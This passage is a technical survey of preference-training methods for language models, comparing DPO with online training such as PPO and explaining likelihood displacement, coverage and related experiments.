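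The training step itself shows how this can happen. Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make reply $y$ more likely as quickly as possible. Rafailov and colleagues show that a DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. The step is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. For a small step, the log probability of the chosen reply then changes in proportion to

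$$\|g(y_w)\|^2 - \langle g(y_w),\, g(y_l)\rangle$$

The first term is the direct effect of raising the chosen reply's probability. The second is the side effect of lowering the rejected reply's probability, which is large when the two replies depend on the parameters in similar ways. If the side effect is larger than the direct effect, the chosen reply becomes less likely, but the loss still falls as long as the rejected reply's probability falls more.

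There is also a purely statistical reason. For replies drawn from the reference model itself,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

so any change to the policy lowers their average log probability. When developers use a public dataset from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues advise them to fine-tune on the chosen replies first. The chosen replies then resemble the reference model's own output, and replies of this kind must become less likely on average. Song and colleagues object that the reference model's output more often resembles the chosen and rejected replies taken together. In that case the average over both kinds must fall, and the chosen replies can gain only if the rejected ones lose more. The inequality holds for new draws from the reference model. A model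 that memorises its training replies can escape it on those particular texts.

Yan and colleagues give another explanation. They treat the loss as a function of the two replies' probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen and $\pi^-$ for the rejected, and compare its slopes:

$$\frac{\partial \ell / \partial \pi^-}{\partial \ell / \partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As the rejected reply becomes rare, the slope for it grows and the slope for the chosen reply shrinks. Yan and colleagues argue that training then does little more than suppress rejected replies, and that it also makes chosen replies less likely when they share words with the rejected ones. In their toy model with 4 prompts and 10 replies, the chosen replies first gained probability and later lost it to two replies that appeared in no pair. However, the imbalance depends on the units. The two slopes are always equal in size when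 measured against log probabilities, and Yan and colleagues report in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens (words or word-pieces) are of similar scale.

### When both fall and the model improves

Yan and colleagues also trained two language models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on pairs of solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark. They varied the source of the replies. The chosen solutions were either the best of the 33B model's own eight attempts, as judged by GPT-4, or the model solutions supplied with the dataset. The rejected ones were either the worst of the same eight attempts or the work of Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The results for the 33B model, with average log probabilities per token before and after DPO, were:

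| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen, before → after | Rejected, before → after | Solutions with top marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | −0.360 → −0.363 | −0.363 → −0.367 | 29.9% |
| Dataset | The model itself | −1.431 → −1.273 | −0.353 → −0.425 | 29.2% |
| The model itself | Weaker model | −0.346 → −0.344 | −1.120 → −1.433 | 28.2% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | −1.284 → −1.227 | −1.145 → −1.223 | 28.6% |

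Before DPO, the model earned top marks on 25.7% of the test problems. The preferred and rejected replies both became less likely only when both came from the model itself, as the statistical argument would suggest. That setting also produced the most top marks.

The pattern is clearer in the 13B model, which was trained on the same pairs. When the 33B model wrote both replies in each pair, the log probability per token of the chosen solutions fell from −0.918 to −0.968, while the share of top marks rose from 6.0% to 7.9%. The other three settings raised the probability of the chosen solutions but reduced the share of top marks to between 3.2% and 4.8%.

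These small changes per token add up. In a solution of 300 tokens, a fall of 0.05 in log-probability per token makes the exact text about three million times less likely. The model can still solve more problems, because a correct solution can be written in a vast number of ways and the fall applies to only one of them. The probability of a chosen text is therefore a poor measure of whether training has worked. One also needs to know which replies became more likely.

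### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen replies' probability "likelihood displacement". They describe it as benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and as catastrophic if they are much worse. To study it in the simplest case, they used prompts from the Persona dataset, each containing a statement, and trained models to reply with a single token that agrees or disagrees with it. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

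| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens of opposite or different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
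| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to variants of the chosen one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". When they had similar meanings, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. The experiment used one pair of one-token replies, so conflicts between pairs, or long replies with many words in common, cannot explain the result. The effect also occurred in models that had not gone through the initial fine-tuning.

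Razin and colleagues explain the result by how a language model chooses its next token. The network computes a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* $h$, from the text so far. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. To make "No" more likely than "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. This also raises or lowers every other token's score, depending on how $W_z$ lines up with that difference.

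Suppose a single number measures how negative a word is, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so training on a preference for "No" over "Never" makes the model less negative. In one step, the score of "Never" falls by 2 units and that of "No" by 1, while that of "Yes" rises by 1. This satisfies the preference, but "Yes" gains the most. This matches the three-reply example, with "Never", "No" and "Yes" in the places of A, B and a terrible C.

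For longer replies, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from their analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes over the course of the chosen reply, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

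The formula has the same structure as the expression for the change in a chosen reply's log probability, but with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the reply's probability will fall. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1, so the prediction needed an empirical test.

The researchers ranked the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by their CHES scores. They then trained models separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen replies, in every model. The sets with the lowest scores made chosen replies more likely. Ranking pairs by the number of edits between the two replies did not predict the falls, so the results did not support Pal and colleagues' suspicion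 about replies that differ in few words. The CHES score partly reflects length, because pairs with a longer rejected reply tend to score higher.

### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues then tested a case in which displacement could do harm. They gave two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unsafe prompts from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model classified them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal, and if both replies were of the same kind, a reward model picked the better one. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, solely to make it refuse.

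Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much as they had learned to prefer "No" to "Never" in the smaller experiment. Training moved probability from both refusals to harmful answers. The models had already given such answers to some prompts before training, so in this sense DPO reweighted what the reference model could write. But it made replies outside the pairs more likely, and this went against the stated preference for refusals.

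The pairs came from the models themselves and had new judgments, so old data or data from other models did not cause this failure. It depended on what the pairs contained. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Most of the removed pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for the chosen reply, also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate by less. Training on a separate set of human-labeled replies from a range of models caused no displacement.

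Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is usually benign in ordinary use. They also find it hard to describe in general which replies will gain probability. Their refusal experiment was easy to interpret because each reply clearly either refused or did not.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen reply and of replies similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected reply, and had almost no effect on unrelated replies. Supporters of offline training count on this generalisation to similar replies. With many pairs, each pair's update also affected similar replies in other pairs, and the paper suggests that this interference may be one cause of falling chosen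 probabilities. Razin and colleagues' experiments with a single pair show that interference between pairs cannot be the only cause.

DPO can also make unwanted replies more likely while the chosen replies gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability may shift to a third reply that nobody preferred, especially one that was already likely before DPO. In an accompanying experiment, the chosen replies became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended, but the third reply also became more likely, which developers would have missed if they tracked only the two replies in each pair.

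*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes several patterns that can occur while the loss improves. Both replies in a pair may lose probability while the gap between them widens. Probability may also concentrate on a few outputs the model was already confident in, or replies that were already unlikely may become far less likely. These patterns occur because DPO controls the gap between the two replies but not their absolute probabilities or how probability is distributed among other replies.

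DPO can therefore do more than reweight the replies in its fixed pairs. Its theoretical optimum covers every reply the reference model could write, and in practice it regularly moves probability to replies outside the pairs. Later work deliberately uses this shift to improve stronger models by training them on pairs of weak replies. But a reply can gain probability either because it shares the qualities that made the chosen replies better or merely because training pushes the model away from the rejected replies and towards it. The DPO loss is the same in both cases, and a frozen reward model that generalises in the same way does not distinguish them either.

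## Controlled comparisons of fresh sampling and fixed pairs, 2024

In 2024, several groups used the small and medium-sized language models of the time to compare training directly on fixed pairs with sampling new replies and scoring them with a frozen reward model. It was not obvious that sampling would work better, since the reward model learns only from the same pairs. Fresh samples usually led to better replies, but the advantage ranged from large to negligible depending on the task.

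### Obstacles to a fair comparison

The simplest test is to run PPO and DPO with the same starting model and the same pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI did this with a 13-billion-parameter model and five preference datasets. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. These results don't show that fresh samples caused the improvement, because PPO also uses a different loss, a separate reward model and more computation.

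Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, ran PPO on APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, and allowed each model five attempts per problem. With small batches, PPO reduced the share of introductory problems solved from the starting model's 38.6% to 18.0%, a result that on its own would have suggested that online training does harm. When the researchers normalised the training signal, enlarged the batches and gradually updated the reference model towards the policy, the share rose to 44.4%.

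The result also depends on when training stops. Quality rises and then falls as over-optimisation sets in, so a comparison may measure one method near its peak and the other well past it. In some experiments, a program checks every fresh sample against the correct answer. The online method then has fresh labels as well as fresh samples, and either could explain its lead.

### The same loss with and without sampling

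Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed most of these differences. Working at Google DeepMind, they used the same loss for online and offline training and changed only the source of the pairs. Their loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), is a close relative of DPO:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

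As before, $\rho$ is a reply's current probability divided by its probability at the start. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in $\log \rho$ between the chosen and rejected replies widens, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap is 5, which means the chosen reply's $\rho$ should be about 148 times the rejected reply's.

In the offline runs, the pairs came from a fixed dataset. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two replies to each prompt, and a frozen preference model picked the better one. (A preference model reads both replies together and predicts which one wins, while a reward model scores each reply separately.)

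Like Gao and colleagues in 2022, the researchers used a large model in place of human judges. They trained this 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on the human choices in each dataset, then used it to relabel all the pairs. They trained the offline policies on the relabelled pairs, and the online policies on the choices of a smaller preference model that had been trained on the same relabelled pairs. Online training therefore used fresh samples but no new golden labels, and its labels were less accurate than the golden ones used for the offline policies.

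The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each. The four datasets were OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and Chat Arena, which contains users' votes between different chatbots' answers. Tang and colleagues measured quality by having the golden model compare each policy's replies with those of a fixed, very strong opponent, a policy trained online on the golden model's choices. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting model to compare policies that had moved equally far from it. They did not try to equalise the amount of computation.

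On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell for both kinds of training. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rate was higher on every dataset. Their lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, penalty and training length offline but used one fixed configuration online, so unequal tuning does not explain the lead, although earlier work had tuned that configuration on the summary task. All the prompts came from the training sets, so the experiment doesn't show how the policies would compare on new prompts.

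### Better replies in the data did not close the gap

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations. One, coverage, was that a fixed dataset may contain too narrow a range of replies, whereas an online run goes through many different replies from a changing policy. They saved all of the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and the preference model's choices, then trained a new policy offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, since the same starting model receives the same updates, so the informative test was to shuffle them first.

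The shuffled dataset contained every reply the online policy had trained on, including its best ones. On most of the datasets, training on it was hardly better than training on the original pairs. The exception was Chat Arena, where shuffled data brought the offline policy close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped once the order was mixed enough. A pair seems to be most useful when the policy is likely to write replies like the two it contains. Shuffling gives an untrained policy pairs that only a much-improved policy would write, and later gives the improved policy weak replies it no longer writes.

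The second explanation was that the original replies were too poor. To test this, the researchers sampled new pairs of high-quality replies from the final online policy and had the golden model, the experiment's standard of truth, label them. They then trained the starting model on these pairs for up to 20,000 steps. The resulting policy's replies were only slightly better than the starting model's and far worse than those it had trained on.

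One possible reason lies in the loss. A pair of excellent replies shows which is better, but not how either compares with what the policy currently writes. The policy can fit the pair even if both replies become less likely. Tang and colleagues point out that the standard theory predicts an improvement over the policy that wrote the data. They suspect the prediction fails because the theory assumes this policy covers all possible replies, which in practice it does not.

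They then varied the two replies in each pair separately. Pairs worked best when at least one reply came from the starting model or a similar one. The original dataset met this condition because the researchers had first fine-tuned the starting model on all the replies in it. Pairing the starting model's replies with those of an online policy after 800 steps also worked, but not consistently better than the original pairs. Pairs of replies from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies worked badly, even though the replies clearly differed in quality. Offline training on pairs that the model might have written itself can thus produce a solid initial improvement, much like the early stage of an online run.

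### Ranking replies and writing them

The results did not support a third explanation, that offline policies are poor judges. Any policy can be used as a judge by treating the reply with the larger $\log \rho$ as the one it prefers. By this measure, the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online policies stayed below 50%, the level expected by chance. Yet the online policies wrote better replies. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy also had little correlation with win rate.

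A model can rank two texts without being able to write either. In all the experiments, the chosen replies in the original data became less likely during training, most sharply in the offline runs. An offline policy can learn to rank these pairs well while shifting probability from their replies to others that nobody has compared. In online training, the current policy writes the replies in each pair, so each update directly changes its usual output.

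The separate preference model was a better judge than any of the policies, with 70% to 90% accuracy on its training data. This may have contributed to the online advantage. Its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original replies, which fits the eventual decline in the win rate. None of the policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance. In theory, an ideally trained policy would rank them correctly if a single hidden score underlies the judge's choices. All the policies were therefore probably far from the optimum at which online and offline training would be equivalent.

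### Effects of the loss and of model size

The fourth test replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better reply in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets for which the researchers describe results, with Chat Arena again the exception. But with this loss, training on shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. Good replies in the data were thus enough for a policy that learned by imitation, but not for one that learned from the contrast between two replies. Developers cannot use this as a shortcut, because they would have to complete an online run to get the shuffled data.

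In the last test, the researchers used larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and kept the same preference model. The peak win rate generally increased. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed considerably, which suggests that larger models depend less on the order of the pairs. The gap between online training and training on the original pairs narrowed much more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would close.

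### Where the best replies lie

The repeated exceptions on Chat Arena suggest that the value of fresh samples depends on the task. A month earlier, Tajwar and colleagues had investigated this by controlling how likely the best replies were under the reference model.

They began with a bandit problem, in which a learner acts, receives a reward and starts again. Each reply consisted of ten tokens from a vocabulary numbered 0 to 99. A token $a$ earned

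$$R(a) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a - c}{10}\right)^2\right)$$

and the reward for the reply was the average over its tokens. The reference model favoured tokens around 15. In one version of the problem the best token was $c = 20$, and in the other it was $c = 70$. According to the formula for the reference model, token 70 is about an eighth as likely as token 20. Ten 70s in a row are therefore roughly a billion times less likely than ten 20s, and no realistic number of samples from the reference model would contain them. But a reply with even one token near 70 earns slightly more than a reply with none, so a policy that keeps sampling can approach the best reply in small steps.

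The learner repeatedly sampled ten replies per prompt and imitated the best one. The researchers varied how many samples it collected before updating, and thus how outdated the samples were when it used them. Older samples slowed learning considerably when the best token was 70, but much less when it was 20. The bandit experiment used the true reward, so every sample also had a fresh label.

The next experiments used language models and replaced fresh labels with a reward model trained on pairs. The true reward depended only on the reply's length, so the researchers could measure it exactly. The reference model's most typical replies had a length of 203.

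| Task | Best length | Replies in the training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | as short as possible | similar to the reference model's |
| Mode Length | 203 | similar to the reference model's |
| Skew Length | as short as possible | 95% cut short, so mostly unlike the reference model's |

Each PPO update used 64 replies, but the researchers drew between 64 and 256 at a time. When they drew 256, the fourth update used replies from a policy three updates old. In Min Length, fresher samples led to shorter replies in fewer steps. In Skew Length, fresher samples made an even larger difference to the reward model's score. In Mode Length, where the reference model already wrote replies of about the right length, freshness had no significant effect. Two other online algorithms showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs. Fresher samples also helped when a policy with 1.4 billion parameters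 trained on more realistic preferences from the AlpacaFarm benchmark.

These runs compare recent samples with slightly older ones, a much smaller difference than that between online training and a fixed dataset. The result is more striking because even a delay of a few updates had a measurable effect. The delay seems to matter less if a method corrects for it. PPO, which ignores samples that have become too unlikely or too likely under the current policy, could make eight updates from the same replies without harm.

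### Pushing down the rejected replies

Tajwar and colleagues also studied what they call the negative gradient, which actively makes bad replies less likely. Methods including DPO, IPO and PPO have one, while others only make good replies more likely.

Suppose reply lengths in an offline dataset are spread evenly between 100 and 300, and the shorter reply in each random pair is the chosen one. The chosen replies then average 167, and a policy that imitates them will settle at about that length. DPO also lowers the probability of the longer reply in every pair. If the model represents length as a general feature, this makes long replies less likely everywhere and very short ones more likely, including ones shorter than any in the data, because the loss sets no lower limit on length.

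Fresh sampling can also get past 167. A policy that has learned to write replies of this length can sample new ones, imitate the shorter half, and repeat. Each round produces a new dataset with a shorter average length, so even plain imitation can go beyond the original examples. Combining the two factors may help because they work through different mechanisms.

The experiments supported this reasoning. Using only fixed pairs, DPO produced much shorter replies than imitation in Min Length and Skew Length, while the two performed similarly in Mode Length. DPO also improved the reference model by more than imitation did on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. In the bandit problem, giving an imitation method an explicit penalty on the worse replies closed most of the gap between it and IPO.

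In the AlpacaFarm run, DPO made both the chosen and the rejected replies less likely, but the chosen replies became more likely in a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to the UltraFeedback pairs, whose two replies differed more because they often came from models of different ability.

They describe both fresh sampling and pushing down as *mode-seeking*, meaning that these techniques quickly concentrate probability on some of the good replies, whereas imitation spreads it over all of them. For replies with independent scores, they compare one training step of each kind towards an ideal distribution $q$. If $p$ is the current distribution and $\eta$ the step size, the score of reply $y$ changes by

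$$\text{imitation: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - p(y)\big), \qquad \text{mode-seeking: } \eta\, p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The factor $p(y)$ makes the mode-seeking step small for rare replies. Suppose there are only two replies, and the better one has a probability of 0.001 now and 0.9 in the ideal distribution. The imitation step is then about 100 times as large as the mode-seeking step, but developers cannot use it because it requires samples from the ideal distribution, which they do not have. Still, the formulas better explain why mode-seeking training quickly sorts replies that are already fairly likely than why it succeeds when good replies are rare.

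### Combining both factors

The researchers combined the two by sampling several replies from the current policy, ranking them with the frozen reward model, forming pairs and applying the DPO or IPO loss. The table gives the final average reward in the bandit problem with the best token at 70 (higher is better) and the final average length in two of the language tasks (lower is better).

| Method | Fresh samples | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
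|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed pairs | no | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Weighted imitation | yes | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO on fresh pairs | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The first and last rows differ only in where the pairs come from. Fresh pairs improved the result in the bandit problem and in Skew Length. In Min Length, they made no difference to the final length but cut training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. In Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving early. Its figure of 11.8 is uncertain because the reported spread between runs is 14.0, but the combined method reached 0.0 with no spread.

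The Min Length result counts against the view that fixed pairs only allow reweighting of the replies in the data. Offline DPO learned to write replies of length 1 from pairs that resembled the reference model's output, with a typical length of 203. Its replies also ended up shorter than those of PPO, which had both fresh samples and a negative gradient. The researchers suggest that a contrastive loss like DPO's extracts a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch of replies. However, length is about the easiest quality to extrapolate, because shorter is better all the way down to an empty reply, and few qualities that people care about follow one rule so consistently.

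### Solutions that favour unseen replies

Xu and colleagues argued that DPO has a more basic weakness. They proved that every policy PPO can arrive at, using a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, also minimises the DPO loss. The reverse does not hold, so DPO permits additional solutions. Their example has three replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
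| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only training pair ranks reply 1 above reply 2. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever reply 2 has zero probability, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two replies. The policy in the second row therefore minimizes the loss, even though it mostly writes a reply that isn't in the pair. PPO's optimum cannot be this policy, because it gives zero probability to any reply that started with zero probability.

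The example shows what the DPO loss allows, but not what training will do. It also relies on the reference model giving reply 3 a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were even slightly higher, PPO with a reward model that overrated reply 3 could also make it the usual reply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can make such errors. They attribute PPO's advantage to the KL penalty, which applies to the replies the policy samples and so restrains it even outside the data.

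In an experiment with small networks trained on eight prompts and eight possible replies, DPO raised the probability of one reply outside the training pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also gave high scores to some replies outside the pairs, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy.

### Results on dialogue

The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. GPT-4 preferred the offline DPO model's replies to the dataset's chosen replies in 55% of cases and the chosen replies in 24%, with ties in the rest. For PPO, the figures were 57% and 22%. Both methods thus surpassed the data in the weakest sense, by beating the chosen reply to the same prompt, and DPO did so almost as often as PPO. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly, it preferred PPO's replies in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%.

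The gap was far wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The starting model, which had been trained on a different dataset, gave safe replies 41.6% of the time. PPO raised this to 99.5%, but DPO only to 55.4%. Much of the difference came from the mismatch between the model and the pairs. When the researchers first fine-tuned the starting model on safe replies from SafeRLHF, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both replies were unsafe raised the figure to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training on pairs of two refusals, or of two non-refusals, can make a model refuse less.

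Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote new replies, a reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. After four rounds, 99.9% of replies were safe, as many as with PPO, but they were still much less helpful than PPO's. On this dataset, fresh samples therefore accounted for the difference in safety but not in helpfulness.

### Results on programming

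For the programming tasks, the researchers ran each sampled program on test cases and rewarded PPO only if the program passed all of them. They used the same tests to label the pairs for DPO in rounds, so both methods had fresh labels. When the model had found no correct solution, they used one from the dataset for the DPO pair. The table shows the share of APPS problems that at least one of five programs solved.

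| Model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Starting model | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| | DPO in rounds | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| | DPO in rounds | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

With the larger model, PPO's relative gain grew with difficulty. The PPO-trained model solved 1.15 times as many introductory problems as the starting model, 1.8 times as many interview problems and 2.3 times as many competition problems. The smaller model gained nothing at any level. DPO in rounds made both models worse even though it had new replies and nearly perfect labels, which suggests that the loss or its tuning caused the decline.

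On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, offline DPO used the correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems when allowed to write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO in rounds lowered it to 3.2%. The model trained with offline DPO solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. Because DPO made the model lose abilities it had before training, these results are stronger evidence that DPO can be unstable on such data than that a policy must explore to learn programming.

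### How far the findings agree

Tang and colleagues' main comparison and the DPO rows of Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments measure the effect of fresh samples most directly, because the loss stays the same and the judge is frozen. Both show an advantage for fresh samples, although it disappears in some tasks. Xu and colleagues report larger gaps, but these also reflect differences in loss, tuning and, for programming, labels.

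The evidence that the advantage is greatest when good replies are rare comes mainly from Tajwar and colleagues, who deliberately varied how rare they were. The 34B model's results on APPS support this, but the 7B model's do not. Adding better replies to the data is clearly not enough to give a contrastive method the same benefit. Shuffled online data, pairs from a strong policy and correct programs from CodeContests all contained such replies, but offline training on them did not match online training, though it came close on Chat Arena. The data was not connected to the replies that the policy was writing at the time. In another evaluation on CodeContests, Xu and colleagues let each model write 1,000 programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. The starting model solved 12.0% of the problems and the PPO model 21.4%, so online training with PPO solved some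 problems that the starting model had missed in 1,000 attempts. PPO had fresh labels from the test cases, however, so the result does not show that training against a frozen reward model could do the same.

Later work supports the finding, but not in every case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a method which samples only from the starting model needs many more samples to reach high accuracy than DPO on fresh pairs does. However, in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), pairs from other sources sometimes worked better than the model's own, depending on how far its preference training had progressed.

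Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using the same software for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% accuracy and DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO led slightly, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li did not run the online method on models larger than 1.5 billion. The online method's 8.9-point lead did not carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where the best and worst of five methods differed by only 0.54 points. Li attributes much of the spread on GSM8K to how well the models followed the required answer format, which the online method may have taught without improving their reasoning.

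## Why fresh samples help when they bring no new labels, 2024–2026

In experiments from 2024, online training usually beat training on fixed pairs, even when a frozen reward model supplied every score. This was puzzling because all the reward model's information about the judges came from those same pairs. Some researchers have since proposed that fresh samples keep the policy away from replies that nobody has judged. Others have proposed that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, or that each round of sampling makes the next more informative.

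### Why sampling adds no information about preferences

Swamy and colleagues base the puzzle on the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Suppose that $A$ influences $B$ and $B$ influences $C$, but $A$ has no other route to $C$. Then $C$ cannot tell us more about $A$ than $B$ does:

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;B)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Here $A$ is what the judges prefer, $B$ is the fixed set of pairs, and $C$ is everything that developers make from the pairs, including the reward model, its scores for fresh samples and the final policy. If the reward model has learned from the pairs that judges like short summaries, its scores for a million new summaries only repeat that lesson.

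Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from complete replies to the first word. A language model has far too many possible replies for this to be feasible, so developers sample instead.

The inequality limits how much information about preferences is available, but not how well a learner uses it or how much other information the learner can get. For example, a fresh sample shows what the policy currently writes, which the training pairs cannot.

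### Coverage

Song and colleagues explain the online advantage by coverage. In their analysis, the reference model writes the replies in the pairs, so a reply that it rarely writes is also rare in the data. *Global coverage* holds if, for some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, every possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

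*Global coverage* requires the reference model to give every reply, even nonsense, a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. *Local coverage* requires a similar bound, $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

DPO can fail without global coverage even if it learns almost perfectly from its data. Suppose there are three replies, and the reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The first two have a true reward of 0, so the ideal policy also writes each of them half the time. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both replies. Each then has a probability of

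$$0.5 \times e^{-0.01/0.1} \approx 0.452$$

and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third reply. The pairs give no hint of a problem, because the two covered replies are still equally likely and the DPO loss is at its minimum. In fact, the loss would be just as low if the third reply had 90% of the probability. Song and colleagues limit the leak by assuming that the implicit reward is nearly right for each covered reply, which is more than training on comparisons can ensure. In Xu and colleagues' similar example, by contrast, one reply had to win every comparison.

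Because the reference model never writes the third reply, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the usual objective is minus infinity. A real language model gives every reply some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference model wrote the third reply once in a million tries, the KL divergence would be about 1 and the penalty only 0.1. The harm would then depend on how bad the reply was.

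PPO would quickly detect the shift, because about one in ten of its samples would be the third reply, and each would add a large term to the KL penalty. Computing the penalty requires no judge, only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign. Fresh samples can thus restrain the policy without adding any information about preferences.

### The two guarantees

Let $J$ be the true value of a policy, meaning its average true reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's replies. Song and colleagues prove that

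$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

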